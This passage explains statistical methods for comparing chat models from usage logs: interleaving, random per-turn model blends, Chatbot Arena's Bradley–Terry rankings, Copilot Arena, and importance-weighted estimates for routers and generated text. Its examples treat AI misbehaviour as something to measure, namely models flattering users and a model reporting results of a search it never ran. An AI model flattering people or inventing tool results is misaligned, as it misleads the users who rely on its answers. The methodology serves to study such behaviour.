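Interleaving is faster than A/B testing but does not always pick the same winner. Schuth and colleagues found that team-draft interleaving agreed with A/B measures based on clicks for 63% to 76% of the pairs, and with measures based on the time before a click for only 42% to 53%, which is about chance. When they credited only clicks that a classifier labeled satisfying, agreement with the corresponding A/B measure rose from 71% to 87%. An A/B test as small as the interleaved one would have agreed with the full A/B test about 60% of the time.

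Airbnb uses interleaving as an intermediate step between checks against old logs and A/B tests, to choose candidates for the A/B tests. A check against old logs takes an hour or two but is less accurate than an A/B test, which takes weeks because Airbnb's users typically travel only twice a year.

### A model drawn at random for each turn

Two systems can each supply links to a single list, but a response that alternated between two models' sentences would not make sense. Chat users also react to a response as a whole, so there is no equivalent of a click on one item. The smallest unit that can reasonably be mixed is therefore a complete response. A product can either show two responses to the same message or draw a different model for each turn.

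In *Blending Is All You Need*, Lu, Liu and colleagues (2024) tested a blend of three small models on Chai, the character-chat app where Irvine and colleagues had tested ways of selecting responses. For each turn, the software picked one of the three models with equal probability, and that model replied based on the conversation so far. Other groups of users received one of the three models alone or OpenAI's much larger GPT-3.5. On day 20, the blend had higher engagement and retention than any of the four single models.

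Lu and colleagues compared only the groups' engagement and retention, but the blend's log also contains a small experiment at every turn. The draw does not depend on anything in the conversation, so on average each model receives the same mix of histories. If $M_k$ is the model drawn for turn *k* and *b* marks whether its response shows the behavior, then

$$E[b \mid M_k = A] - E[b \mid M_k = B] = E_{h \sim \text{blend}}\big[r_A(h) - r_B(h)\big]$$

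where *h* is a history from the blend. This is a valid estimate for the next response, but only on histories that other models partly wrote. Lu and colleagues think this mixing helps explain the blend's success, since each model can pick up traits from the others' responses.

The same influence can distort a comparison of behavior rates. Suppose that flattery encourages more flattery, and that a model's chance of flattering depends only on whether the previous response flattered. In long conversations the rates settle at:

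| | After an ordinary response | After a flattering response | Overall, alone | Overall, in a 50–50 blend |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 2% | 22% | 2.5% | 4% |
| Model B | 12% | 52% | 20% | 16% |

The gap between A and B is 17.5 points when each model holds its own conversations and 12 points in the blend. It shrinks because each model often continues from the other's responses, so A flatters more after B's flattery and B flatters less after A's plainer responses. An analyst cannot solve this by keeping only conversations that a single model wrote, because with three models and ten responses per conversation, only about one in 20,000 would qualify.

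If A reports the results of a search it never ran, B may cite those results on the next turn without fabricating anything itself. The definition of lying about tools has to specify whether B's response counts, and the log has to record which model wrote each earlier response.

### Side-by-side pairs and public arenas

When a product shows two responses to one message, both models answer the same context. *Chatbot Arena* (Chiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) describes the best-known public example, a free website of the same name. A visitor types any prompt, receives answers from two unnamed models, and votes for one, for a tie or for "both are bad". The site reveals the models' names only after the vote. By January 2024 it had collected about 240,000 votes from 90,000 users.

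Visitors choose the prompts but not the models, so a model can't score well merely by attracting easier questions. However, the results apply only to the kinds of conversation people have on the site. Those conversations averaged 1.3 turns, so they provide little evidence about flattery that develops over a long exchange. If a visitor continues past the first turn, each model's history contains its own earlier answer, so the two contexts are no longer identical.

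To turn votes into a ranking, Arena fits the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each chat model *i* a score $s_i$ and sets

$$P(i \text{ beats } j) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(s_i - s_j)}}$$

The difference between two models' scores is the logarithm of the odds that one beats the other, so odds multiply along a chain of comparisons. If A beats B in 60% of votes and B beats C in 60%, the odds are 1.5 each time. The scoring model predicts odds of 2.25 for A against C, or a win rate of 69%, even if nobody has compared them. This method requires every model to connect to every other through shared opponents. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) explains that it also assumes an unbiased sample of comparisons.

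Ties need a separate rule, because the basic model allows only wins and losses. According to *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences* (2025), Arena counts a tie as half a win and half a loss. That study also found that removing a handful of votes can change which models rank at the top.

### Uneven pairs and related models

Arena doesn't show all pairs equally often. Chiang and colleagues favored pairs for which another vote would reduce the uncertainty most, and these often had similar strength. Suppose that A wins 50% of votes against its close rival B and 80% against the weaker C, but the site shows A with B nine times as often. A's raw win rate is 53%. If each vote instead gets a weight of one over the probability of its pair, both opponents count equally and A's win rate is 65%. The next section treats this kind of weighting in general. Arena's version adds the weight to the fit of the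 scores:

$$\hat{s} = \arg\min_s \sum_t \frac{1}{P(a_t)}\; \ell\big(H_t,\, p_s(a_t)\big)$$

Here $a_t$ is the pair shown for vote *t*, $P(a_t)$ is the probability of showing it, $H_t$ is the result, $p_s(a_t)$ is the win probability that the scores predict, and $\ell$ is a penalty for predicting the result badly. The weights matter because the Bradley–Terry model is an approximation, and the best approximation depends on how often each pair appears in the data. If the model were exactly right, uneven sampling would affect only the precision of the scores.

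The approximation is weakest for closely related models, such as two versions of the same model. Bakshi, Bose and colleagues (2026) analyzed 1.8 million Arena votes in *Similar Models, Broken Odds*. Llama 3 70B beat Llama 3 8B in 64.7% of the 7,797 decisive votes between them, although their results against shared opponents implied only 60.3%. Across pairs of versions of the same model, the log-odds of winning were 1.37 times as large as the scores predicted, with an interval from 1.20 to 1.76. At that ratio, a model predicted to win 70% of votes would win 76%.

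The researchers' explanation is that near-copies differ in only a few details, so the better one wins more consistently, while votes between unrelated models depend more on taste. The effect for versions depends on how the analysis treats ties, and it falls to 1.21 when a modified statistical model includes all of them. The correction barely changes the order of the leaderboard. But the public scores may understate the difference between a company's new and old versions, so a company checking whether users prefer the new one should use direct votes between the two if it has enough.

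Bakshi and colleagues also cite evidence that companies have tested models privately on Arena. This can inflate a score if a company submits several variants and publishes only the best. The highest-scoring of ten equally good variants scores on average about 1.5 standard errors above its true level.

### Adjusting for length and style

Voters may reward long or heavily formatted answers regardless of what they contain. *VisionArena* (2024), which collected votes on models that interpret images, attributes the high rank of one open model, InternVL2, largely to its response style rather than its ability. Arena's style control adds differences in length and formatting to the Bradley–Terry model:

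$$\log \frac{P(i \text{ beats } j)}{P(j \text{ beats } i)} = s_i - s_j + \beta^\top (z_i - z_j)$$

The vector $z_i$ describes the style of model *i*'s answer, and $\beta$ measures how much each style feature affects votes. Suppose A beats B in 60% of votes, or log-odds of 0.405. If A's longer answers account for 0.30 of that, 0.105 remains, and the adjusted win rate is about 53%.

The 60% reflects people's preferences between the answers as written, while the adjusted figure of 53% estimates what they would prefer if the answers had the same length. The model determines the length of its answer, whereas the user chooses the topic, so adjusting for length removes part of the difference between the models. The 53% can be too low if longer answers won partly because they contained more useful information. Neither figure corrects for flattery, which can be short and needs no formatting.

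### Arenas inside coding tools

People who visit a website to compare models may ask different questions than people at work do. *Copilot Arena* (Chi, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared models inside a code editor. Its extension showed two suggested completions, one above the other, and the programmer accepted the top one with Tab or the bottom one with Shift+Tab. Over three months, 1,642 users cast 11,604 votes on ten models.

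The ranking correlated at 0.62 with Chatbot Arena's coding ranking and at 0.48 with its general ranking. The type of task seems to be one reason for the difference. When Chi and colleagues compared website and server work with algorithm problems, 28 of the 90 possible differences in win rate between models changed substantially, but only 6 did when they compared Python with other programming languages. Preferences therefore depend on the mix of contexts as much as behavior rates do.

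The researchers' prompt around each request also affected the results. Many chat models struggled to fill a gap in the middle of a file until the researchers changed the instructions and processed the output. In a separate test, these changes raised the success rate of Llama 3.1 70B from 7.4% to 49% and that of Claude 3.5 Sonnet from 56.1% to 73.0%. So the arena compared models within its own software. It couldn't include GitHub Copilot, the established product, because its model was not available to outside developers.

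Programmers chose the top completion 86% of the time. The extension randomized the order, so this bias did not favor any model, but it could hide differences between models. Suppose 72% of voters accept the top completion without reading the other, and 28% compare both. The top completion then gets 86% of votes. If the voters who compare both prefer one model 70% of the time, that model wins only 0.72 × 50% + 0.28 × 70% = 55.6% of all votes.

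The real voters took a median of 6 seconds to accept the top completion, so they were not simply pressing Tab by reflex. They took 9 seconds to accept the bottom one, and longer still when the two were similar, which suggests that they compared them. *Comparing Developer and LLM Biases in Code Evaluation* (2026) therefore kept only votes for the bottom completion when it reused these logs. In the example, this filter recovers the 70% exactly, because careless voters never choose the bottom. But if everyone compares and merely leans toward the top, a completion has to be much better to be chosen from the bottom, and the filter exaggerates the differences between models.

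The extension served over 4.5 million suggestions, roughly 390 for each vote. Programmers were less likely to accept either completion when they had to wait longer. The extension showed both completions only once the slower one was ready, so the delay couldn't favor either one. The researchers also paired fast models more often, which cut the median wait from 1.61 to 1.07 seconds. Both the waiting and the pairing affect which contexts and models appear in the votes.

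### From preferences to behavior rates

A vote records which response a user preferred, whereas a behavior rate requires a label for each response. If A wins 60% of votes against B, both models might flatter constantly or neither might flatter at all. But side-by-side pairs are excellent material for measuring flattery, because two models have answered exactly the same context. The analyst can ignore the votes and have a grader label both responses. Take 10,000 pairs:

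| | B flatters | B does not flatter |
|---|---|---|
| **A flatters** | 300 | 900 |
| **A does not flatter** | 400 | 8,400 |

A flatters in 12% of contexts and B in 7%. The difference depends only on the pairs in which one model flatters and the other does not:

$$\hat\Delta = \frac{n_{A\text{ only}} - n_{B\text{ only}}}{N} = \frac{900 - 400}{10{,}000} = 5 \text{ points}$$

If the pairs are independent and the labels are correct, the 95% interval runs from 4.3 to 5.7 points. This result applies to the next response in the sampled contexts. A grader should label each response separately instead of picking the more flattering of the two, because their order can affect the choice. *Subjective Code Preferences in Experts and Large Language Models* (2026) found severe position bias when language models judged which of two pieces of code fitted a stated preference, although commercial models were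 less affected.

The sample has to include pairs that nobody voted on. Suppose users vote on 10% of pairs that contain flattery and 5% of the others. Among the 580 pairs with votes, A flatters in 20.7% and B in 12.1%, a gap of 8.6 points, while the gap across all pairs is 5 points. Random assignment made the models comparable on every context, but an analyst who looks only at pairs with votes sees a sample that overrepresents contexts where a model flattered.

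The votes can still show whether users like the behavior. Suppose everyone votes, users prefer the flattering response in 65% of the 1,300 pairs where only one model flatters, and they split evenly on the rest. A then wins 585 + 140 + 4,350 = 5,075 votes, or 50.8%. The two models look nearly tied, although A flatters 1.7 times as often. If B's other responses were very slightly better, A's flattery could cancel out that advantage in the vote count or even put A ahead.

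People may prefer a flattering response because it agrees with them, or because it is also longer or friendlier, and the votes alone are not enough to tell which. Either way, a higher win rate is not evidence that a model flatters less. OpenAI relied partly on such preferences when it approved the flattering GPT-4o update of April 2025.

Choosing between responses can also affect the rest of the conversation. If the product keeps only the preferred response in the history and users tend to prefer flattery, later turns will follow more flattering text than either model produces on average. An analyst comparing later turns should therefore use conversations in which the user saw only one response per turn.

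## Importance weighting when the choice is among a few models

Chatbot Arena uses importance weighting to correct for sampling some model pairs more often than others. The same method works for any product that chooses among a few models at random and records the probabilities. The usual example is a router, a program that sends each request to one of several models. Frauen, Brockschmidt and colleagues (2026) point out in *Causal Methods for LLM Development and Evaluation* that a larger model can look worse in a router's log because the router sent it harder requests.

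### Inverse propensity scoring

Suppose that a router labels each request easy or hard and then picks model A or B at random. It sends easy requests to B with probability 0.1 and hard ones with probability 0.6. The analyst wants to know how often B would make some error, such as citing a search that it never ran, if it received all the traffic. The log holds 1,000 requests:

| | Requests | Sent to B | B's errors | Sent to A | A's errors |
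|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 800 | 80 | 4 | 720 | 54 |
| Hard | 200 | 120 | 24 | 80 | 24 |

The raw error rate is 14% for B (28 of 200) and 9.75% for A (78 of 800). But 60% of B's requests were hard, compared with 20% of all requests. Inverse propensity scoring, or IPS, is the propensity weighting described earlier, and here the router's own records supply the probabilities. One of B's easy requests then stands for 10 easy requests, and one of its hard ones for 1.67:

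$$\frac{4/0.1 + 24/0.6}{1000} = 8\%$$

The same calculation gives 12% for A. B makes fewer errors than A on both kinds of request, so the raw rates were another case of Simpson's paradox.

In general, let $\pi_0(a \mid x)$ be the probability that the logging router sent context *x* to model *a*, and let $\pi(a \mid x)$ be the probability under the target router. If $b_i$ is 1 when response *i* shows the behavior and 0 otherwise, then

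$$\hat R_{\text{IPS}} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^n w_i\, b_i, \qquad w_i = \frac{\pi(a_i \mid x_i)}{\pi_0(a_i \mid x_i)}$$

When the target sends everything to B, A's responses get a weight of zero. A target that leaves easy requests with A and sends hard ones to B uses both models' responses, and its error rate would be (54/0.9 + 24/0.6)/1000 = 10%. An evaluator can therefore use one log to evaluate many undeployed routers. *Causal Judge Evaluation* (2025) defines the same ratio for whole written responses, where overlap is much harder to get.

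IPS is unbiased because the logging probabilities cancel. Averaged over the router's random choices, a request with context *x* contributes

$$\sum_a \pi_0(a \mid x)\,\frac{\pi(a \mid x)}{\pi_0(a \mid x)}\, r_a(x) = \sum_a \pi(a \mid x)\, r_a(x)$$

which is the behavior rate under the target router. This requires overlap and correctly recorded probabilities. The choice of model must also be unrelated to how the response would turn out, once *x* is fixed. Jin and Syrgkanis note that standard off-policy evaluation assumes this last condition. A random draw guarantees it, whatever unrecorded motives users have.

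The weights cost precision. Half of the 8% comes from four errors on easy requests, and a fifth would have raised the estimate to 9%. The effective sample size gives a rough idea of the loss:

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{(\sum_i w_i)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2} = \frac{1000^2}{80 \times 10^2 + 120 \times 1.67^2} = 120$$

B's 200 responses carry about as much information as 120 equally weighted ones. If the router had sent B only 1% of easy requests, the figure would be about 12. The variance itself, when the target is to send everything to B, is

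$$\frac{1}{n}\left[\sum_c p(c)\,\frac{r_B(c)}{\pi_0(B \mid c)} - R_B^2\right]$$

where $p(c)$ is the share of requests of type *c*. In the example, the standard error is 2.1 points and the 95% interval runs from 3.8% to 12.2%.

A company that plans such an evaluation can choose better probabilities in advance. *Logging Policy Design for Off-Policy Evaluation* (2026) optimizes them to minimize the error of later IPS estimates. In the example, sending B one sixth of the easy requests and one third of the hard ones would reduce the standard error to 1.9 points with the same 200 requests. But the best probabilities depend on error rates that nobody knows yet, and often on target routers that nobody has designed.

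### Self-normalized and clipped weights

IPS can produce impossible rates. Suppose that B happens to receive 90 easy requests instead of 80 and again errs on 4 of them. The estimated error rate is still 8%, but the same formula puts the share of error-free responses at 102%. The weights now add up to 1,100, although the log holds only 1,000 requests. The self-normalized estimator divides by the sum of the weights instead:

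$$\hat R_{\text{SN}} = \frac{\sum_i w_i b_i}{\sum_i w_i}, \qquad \widehat{\mathrm{Var}} = \frac{\sum_i w_i^2\,(b_i - \hat R_{\text{SN}})^2}{(\sum_i w_i)^2}$$

This gives 7.3% and 92.7%, which add up to 100%. The estimator is slightly biased in a small log, but Swaminathan and Joachims prove in *The Self-Normalized Estimator for Counterfactual Learning* that it approaches the true value as the log grows. *Optimal Baseline Corrections for Off-Policy Contextual Bandits* (2024) calls it a common default, partly because it has no parameter to tune. The estimator is hardly more precise than IPS for a rare error, but it cuts the standard error for the share of error-free responses from 8.4 points to 2.1.

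Clipping limits how much a single response can count:

$$\hat R_M = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i \min(w_i, M)\, b_i$$

A limit of *M* = 8 in the original log lowers the standard error from 2.1 to 1.8 points but lowers the estimate from 8% to 7.2%. The trade is worthwhile with 1,000 requests. With 10,000, the standard error of plain IPS would be only 0.7 points, while the bias from clipping would still be 0.8 points. Because a behavior rate can't be negative, clipping lowers the estimate on average and makes the model look better behaved than it is.

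Bottou and colleagues use a stricter version that sets large weights to zero and reports how much this could matter. If the remaining weights average $\bar W$, the target policy would have made a share $1 - \bar W$ of its choices in the discarded region. The behavior rate there lies somewhere between 0 and 1, so

$$\bar R \le R \le \bar R + (1 - \bar W)$$

where $\bar R$ is the clipped rate. The width of this range reflects what the logging policy failed to explore, and collecting more data in the same way won't shrink it. Ordinary sampling error comes on top, and more data does reduce that.

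### Predicting the outcomes

The direct method uses no weights. The analyst fits a model $\hat r_a(x)$ that predicts how often each chat model shows the behavior in each context, and averages the predictions over the target router's choices:

$$\hat R_{\text{DM}} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i \sum_a \pi(a \mid x_i)\, \hat r_a(x_i)$$

The variance is usually low because no response gets a large weight. The bias is the average prediction error, $E_\pi[\Delta]$ with $\Delta = \hat r - r$, and it can be large. The log has few examples of choices the logging router rarely made, so the predictions may be worst for those choices, even if the target router makes them often.

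The doubly robust estimator starts from the same predictions and uses the weighted outcomes to correct them:

$$\hat R_{\text{DR}} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i \Big[\sum_a \pi(a \mid x_i)\,\hat r_a(x_i) + w_i\big(b_i - \hat r_{a_i}(x_i)\big)\Big]$$

Prediction-powered inference has the same structure, with human labels in place of the weighted outcomes. *Doubly Robust Policy Evaluation and Optimization* (2015) derives the bias of all three methods. Let $\varrho$ be the true probability of the logged choice divided by the recorded one, and let $\Delta$ be the predicted outcome minus the true expected outcome. The bias is $E_\pi[\Delta]$ for the direct method, $-E_\pi[(1-\varrho)\,r]$ for IPS and $E_\pi[(1-\varrho)\,\Delta]$ for the doubly robust estimator. The doubly robust estimator is therefore unbiased if either the recorded probabilities or the predictions are right.

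The doubly robust estimate also helps when the logged probabilities and the predictions are both slightly wrong. Suppose the logged probability for B's easy requests is 0.125 instead of 0.1, and the prediction for them is 6% instead of 5%. IPS is then 0.8 points too low and the direct method 0.8 points too high, while the doubly robust estimate is off by only 0.16 points.

When the probabilities are right and the target sends everything to B, the variance is

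$$\frac{1}{n}\left[\mathrm{Var}(r_B) + E\!\left(\frac{r_B(1-r_B)}{\pi_0}\right) + E\!\left(\frac{1-\pi_0}{\pi_0}\,\Delta^2\right)\right]$$

Setting $\hat r = 0$ turns this into the variance of IPS. Better predictions shrink only the last term. The middle term comes from the randomness of the errors themselves, and it makes up 94% of the IPS variance in the example. This table compares the methods, taking the example's error rates as the true ones:

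| Method | Average estimate | Bias (points) | Standard error (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| IPS | 8.0% | 0 | 2.1 |
| Self-normalized | about 8.0% | close to 0 | 2.1 |
| Clipped at 8 | 7.2% | −0.8 | 1.8 |
| Clipped at 5 | 6.0% | −2.0 | 1.3 |
| Direct, one prediction for all requests | 14.0% | +6.0 | 2.5 |
| Direct, separate predictions for easy and hard | 8.0% | 0 | 2.1 |
| Doubly robust, predicting 14% for all | 8.0% | 0 | 2.2 |
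| Doubly robust, separate predictions | 8.0% | 0 | 2.1 |

For a rare behavior, then, the doubly robust estimator mainly helps by protecting against bad predictions or bad probabilities. It improves precision more when the outcome is predictable. *Doubly Robust Policy Evaluation and Optimization* tested this on records of 3.9 million visitors to an internet portal, by sampling them unevenly and estimating the average number of visits, which was already known. The doubly robust estimator's typical error was 13.6% smaller than that of IPS, averaged over the sample sizes.

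### Tests on news and advertising

The best evidence that these methods work comes from products where researchers could compare the estimates with live traffic. Li, Chu and colleagues (2010), in *Unbiased Offline Evaluation of Contextual-bandit-based News Article Recommendation Algorithms*, evaluated programs that chose the main story on Yahoo's front page. They used an event-matching evaluator on a log in which each visitor had seen an article drawn at random from *K* candidates:

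1. Take the next logged visit and ask the new program which article it would show.
2. If it picks the article that the visitor saw, keep the visit, record whether there was a click, and let the program learn from it.
3. Otherwise, discard the visit and leave the program as it was.
4. Report the share of kept visits with a click.

Each visit is kept with probability 1/*K*, whatever the visitor is like, so the kept visits resemble the ones the program would have had live. For a program that doesn't learn, this is the self-normalized estimator with a weight of *K* on kept visits and 0 on the rest. A program that learns is harder to evaluate by weighting, because its choices depend on what it has seen. The evaluator handles this by building up a realistic history.

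This method can discard most of the log. Yahoo's log held about 40 million events, with some 20 articles available at a time, so about 95% of the events went unused. If the logged choices had unequal probabilities, the analyst also has to discard some of the matching events at random. In the router example, the analyst would keep all 80 of B's easy requests but only one in six of its hard ones. On average that leaves 100 requests with 8 errors, which is again an error rate of 8%.

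For a fixed program, the estimated click rates were very close to the live ones on each of the ten days. Li and colleagues first had to count a visitor's repeated views of the same article as one, because live visitors often saw the same article repeatedly and presumably became less likely to click, whereas in the random log the article kept changing. A chat router that draws a model for every request has a similar limitation, because we can't tell from its log how people behave once they are used to B.

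Bottou and colleagues applied weighting to a setting that could take any value, the minimum score an advertisement needed to appear above Bing's search results. For each of 22 million pages over five weeks, the engine multiplied this minimum by a random number that averaged 1 and fell between 0.52 and 1.74 in 95% of cases. To estimate the effect of a different minimum, they weighted each page by the probability density of its random number under the new setting, divided by the density under the old one. They also ran a separate group of pages with the minimum reduced by about 18%, and the results closely matched the estimates. The randomization slightly increased the number of advertisements but had no significant effect on clicks or revenue.

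They then improved the estimates by using the probability of the displayed set of ads in the weights instead of the probability of the exact random number. This works because users see the ads but not the minimum score. Many different numbers produce the same set, so the weights are less extreme and the log can cover a wider range of settings. The same applies to a router that adds random noise to a difficulty score. The response depends only on which model received the request, so the weight needs only the probability of choosing that model.

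### Tools and style in a health coach

Weighting can evaluate other decisions in a chat product, as long as there are few options. In *Offline Policy Evaluation of Multi-Turn LLM Health Coaching with Real Users*, Ozolcer and Bae (2025) studied a coach built on the open model Qwen3-235B. They left the model's text generation unchanged and treated two decisions as the action: which tool to use (none, web search, code or email) and whether to answer concisely or in detail. Seven students had 350 exchanges with the coach and rated 280 of them.

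The system had not recorded the probabilities of its choices, so the researchers reconstructed them by training a classifier for each decision. They multiplied the two resulting ratios, which assumes the decisions are independent given the recorded features, and clipped the product at 50. Clipping affected at most 0.29% of the weights, or about one exchange. The tool classifier is a bigger concern because its predicted probabilities were off by about 16 percentage points on average.

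Always using a tool had the highest combined score, 0.304 (interval 0.001 to 0.524), compared with 0.044 (−0.045 to 0.198) for never using one. But never using a tool scored higher on the unweighted measure of tool success and engagement (0.328 against 0.229) and slightly higher on estimated satisfaction. Always using one scored higher only after the researchers weighted the parts of the score differently for users with high and low health literacy.

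Ozolcer and Bae emphasize that constant tool use seemed to harm users with low health literacy and high confidence in their abilities, whose estimated satisfaction fell by 1.4 standard deviations. But the study had only seven people in four groups, so at least one group had no more than one member, and the data can't separate an effect on a type of user from an effect on an individual. The study is more useful as a demonstration of the method than as evidence about tools.

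### Learning a router from logs

Recent work also uses logs to design routers. Tsiourvas, Sun and Perakis (2025), in *Causal LLM Routing*, used SPROUT, a benchmark with answers from 13 models to 44,241 prompts. They simulated a log by keeping one model's outcome per prompt, with better odds for models that had answered correctly. Because the benchmark holds all the answers, they could check how good each learned router really was. The scores below are accuracy in percent, minus a penalty for cost:

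| What the router learned from | No cost penalty | Highest cost penalty |
|---|---|---|
| All models' outcomes | 86.0 | 58.8 |
| Log, ignoring selection | 66.9 | 39.0 |
| Log, separate prediction for each model | 83.3 | 54.3 |
| Log, predictions fitted to doubly robust estimates | 83.5 | 54.6 |
| Log, doubly robust estimates, trained directly to choose | 85.0 | 57.0 |

A log with a thirteenth of the outcomes was nearly as useful as the full data. Most of the gain came from predicting each model's outcome separately, as in the direct method. Doubly robust estimates added only 0.2 or 0.3 points. The simulated selection was mild, since no model was more than 2.7 times as likely as another to answer a prompt and each had at least about a 3% chance. A real router that nearly always sends hard requests to one model would leave much less overlap.

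*OrcaRouter* (2026) reports less encouraging results for routers that learned only from the score of the model they chose. With ten models to choose from, these routers scored between 69.8 and 70.7 on a 100-point scale. Always using the same model scored 70.3, and a perfect router would have scored 80.7.

Swaminathan and Joachims show that a flexible learner can exploit the importance weights, which makes searching a log for the best router riskier than evaluating a single router. If a candidate router picks a different model from the one logged wherever the log contains an error, its estimated error rate under IPS is zero, however bad it is. The weights should average about 1, so an average far from that is a warning. Testing the chosen router on a part of the log not used in the search also exposes the problem.

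### When the router leaves no choice to chance

Many routers apply a fixed rule. If the router in the example had sent every easy request to A, B's part of the log would contain only its 120 hard requests, with 24 errors. B's true error rate is 8%. IPS would give 4%, because it counts the missing easy requests as free of errors. The self-normalized estimator would give 20%, the rate on hard requests alone, and Bottou and colleagues warn against it for this reason when the log leaves some region poorly explored. The average weight would be 0.2 instead of 1, which at least shows that 80% of the traffic is missing. The log can establish only that the rate lies between 4% and 84%, plus sampling error.

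*Counterfactual Tool Ranking under Utility, Cost, and Privilege Constraints* (2026) shows that an unexplored choice cancels out of a comparison when both policies would make it. For example, if the logs contain no easy requests sent to B, an analyst could still compare two routers that both send easy requests to B and differ only on hard ones, even though neither router's total error rate is known.

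A fixed threshold also allows some comparison near the cutoff. *Counterfactual Learning with General Data-generating Policies* (2022) uses the cases close to the boundary between two actions. If the router sends every request with a difficulty score above 0.70 to B, requests scoring 0.69 and 0.71 are probably similar, but the analyst can use them to compare the models only on borderline requests. *Off-Policy Evaluation for Ranking Policies under Deterministic Logging Policies* (2026) handles fixed rankings by using the randomness in which results users click, but a router has no obvious equivalent.

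It is better to add some randomness before collecting the log. *Sayer* (2021), a paper about a system for improving software settings, describes the simplest way, which is to choose at random for a fraction $\epsilon$ of decisions and follow the usual rule for the rest. With two models and $\epsilon$ = 10%, each model receives at least 5% of every kind of request, so no weight exceeds 20.

### Missing probabilities, overrides and later turns

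If the router chose at random but nobody recorded the probabilities, the analyst has to estimate them. Strehl, Langford and Kakade (2010), in *Learning from Logged Implicit Exploration Data*, do this with a regression and never let the estimate in the denominator fall below a floor $\tau$:

$$w = \frac{1}{\max\{\hat\pi_0(a \mid x),\, \tau\}}$$

A small error in a low probability can noticeably change the result. Estimating 0.08 instead of 0.1 for B's easy requests would raise the estimated error rate from 8% to 9%. The floor limits this effect but, like clipping, it makes rarely chosen options look as if they produce less of the behavior. Hidden confounders also become a concern again when the probabilities are estimated, and Frauen and colleagues consider it an open question whether the prompt and the logged context are enough to adjust for how a router assigns requests.

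Strehl and colleagues also show that data from a deterministic routing rule can be usable if the rule changes over time. If a router sent a certain kind of request to A one day and to B the next, and received equal numbers of them on both days, the analyst can treat the probability of each model as one half. This works only if the requests were similar on both days, which is plausible for consecutive weekdays but less so for versions of a router released months apart.

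User overrides can bias the estimate even when the recorded probabilities are correct. Suppose that on 40 of the 720 easy requests sent to A, the user switches to B. These requests were harder than they looked, and B errs on 12 of them. An analyst who groups requests by the model that answered finds 16 errors on B's easy requests, divides by 0.1, and estimates B's overall error rate at 20% instead of 8%. The estimate is too high because each override gets a weight of 10, as if the router had picked B at random, when in fact the user chose it. The log therefore has to record both the router's draw and the model that answered, and the analyst should weight by the draw. If many users override the draw, the result measures the effect of assigning a model, as in an A/B test analyzed by assignment.

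Yahoo's site had a similar problem because unlogged business rules sometimes forced an article onto the page. Li and colleagues found that the ratio of estimated to live click rates varied from day to day but was similar for all the programs on any one day, so their comparisons between programs were reliable even though the absolute rates were not. This was partly because the rules happened to affect all the programs about equally, whereas users who override a router may well avoid one model more than the other.

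In longer conversations, weighting single turns measures only the effect of changing the next response, as with the blend of models on Chai. *The Replay Gap* (2026) finds that scoring a switch of models from static logs fails for agents that take many steps, because the switch changes the situations the agent meets afterwards. The paper's criticism does not extend to single requests. Weighting whole conversations would require multiplying the ratios from every turn. If a router picks B with probability one half at each of ten turns, only one conversation in 1,024 uses B throughout, and it gets a weight of 1,024. If the router instead picks a model once per conversation, with the same probability, a conversation with B gets a weight of 2.

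## Importance weighting when the choice is a whole written response

The multiplication that makes long conversations hard to reweight also happens inside a single response, if the action is the text itself instead of the choice of model. A language model writes one token at a time (a token is a word or part of one), and each token has a probability that depends on everything before it. The probability of a whole response is the product of these probabilities, so its importance weight is a product too:

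$$w(x,a) = \frac{\pi(a \mid x)}{\pi_0(a \mid x)} = \prod_{t=1}^{T} \frac{\pi(a_t \mid x, a_{<t})}{\pi_0(a_t \mid x, a_{<t})}$$

Here $a_t$ is the *t*-th of *T* tokens and $a_{<t}$ is the response up to that point. The analyst gets the numerator by teacher forcing, which means feeding the logged response to the target model and reading off the probability of each token. This is fast because, as *Baselines and Score Centering in Policy Gradient Estimation* (2026) notes, a model can score all the tokens of a finished text in parallel but has to write them one after another. The estimators from the previous section then apply unchanged, so in principle an old log is enough to estimate how often an undeployed model would flatter.

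### How the weights collapse

Suppose that the two models nearly agree. The log of each token's ratio has a variance of 0.02, so a token with a 50% chance under the logging model typically has a chance of between 43% and 58% under the target. If the tokens vary independently, their variances add up, and the log weight of a 500-token response has a variance of 10. A sum of many small independent terms is roughly normal, which makes the weight roughly log-normal. Since the weights must average 1, the effective sample size is then

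$$\frac{n_{\text{eff}}}{n} \approx \frac{(E[w])^2}{E[w^2]} = e^{-\mathrm{Var}(\log w)}$$

For a variance of 10 this is 0.000045, so a million logged responses are worth about 45.

| Response length (tokens) | Variance of the log weight | Effective sample size of a million responses |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 0.5 | 607,000 |
| 50 | 1 | 368,000 |
| 100 | 2 | 135,000 |
| 200 | 4 | 18,000 |
| 500 | 10 | 45 |
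| 1,000 | 20 | less than 1 |

At 500 tokens, half of the responses have weights below 0.007, while about 0.08% of them carry half of the total weight. A log of 1,000 responses contains, on average, less than one of these, so the estimate is usually too low and occasionally far too high. Doubly robust estimation doesn't solve this. Xiang and colleagues show that when most weights are close to zero, its correction to the predictions almost disappears and the estimate keeps the predictions' bias.

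Much of the practical experience with these weights is from reinforcement learning, where a model often trains on responses that a slightly older version of it wrote. *VESPO* (2026), which proposes a training method for this situation, states that the variance of the weights grows exponentially with length. The log-normal formula may be too optimistic. *On the Origin and Evolution of Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) applied it to single tokens while training a small model, Qwen3-1.7B. The formula predicted that the effective sample size would fall below half when the average log ratio reached −0.35, but this happened at −0.15. Tokens are also not independent. If the target is consistently warmer than the logging model, many of its deviations go in the same direction and the variance grows faster.

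*Stable Asynchrony* (2026) notes that clipping introduces bias. With weights this uneven, the bias is large. In the 500-token example, clipping the weights at 8 would keep only 28% of the total weight. If the behavior is unrelated to the weights, the clipped estimate of a true 10% rate would be 2.8%.

*VESPO* describes another repair, which takes the geometric mean of the token ratios instead of their product. In the example, about 95% of the weights would then lie within 1.3% of their average, so the estimate would almost equal the logging model's own rate. Weighting each token separately is no simple fix either. *Baselines and Score Centering* shows that token ratios and whole-response ratios give unbiased estimates of different quantities.

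### Closed models and unreliable probabilities

Often the analyst can't compute the weights. *Causal Judge Evaluation* reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google did not support teacher forcing for their chat models. It found reliable support at only one company that hosts open models, Fireworks AI. A developer can still compute the weights for its own models, but an outside researcher comparing two closed models cannot.

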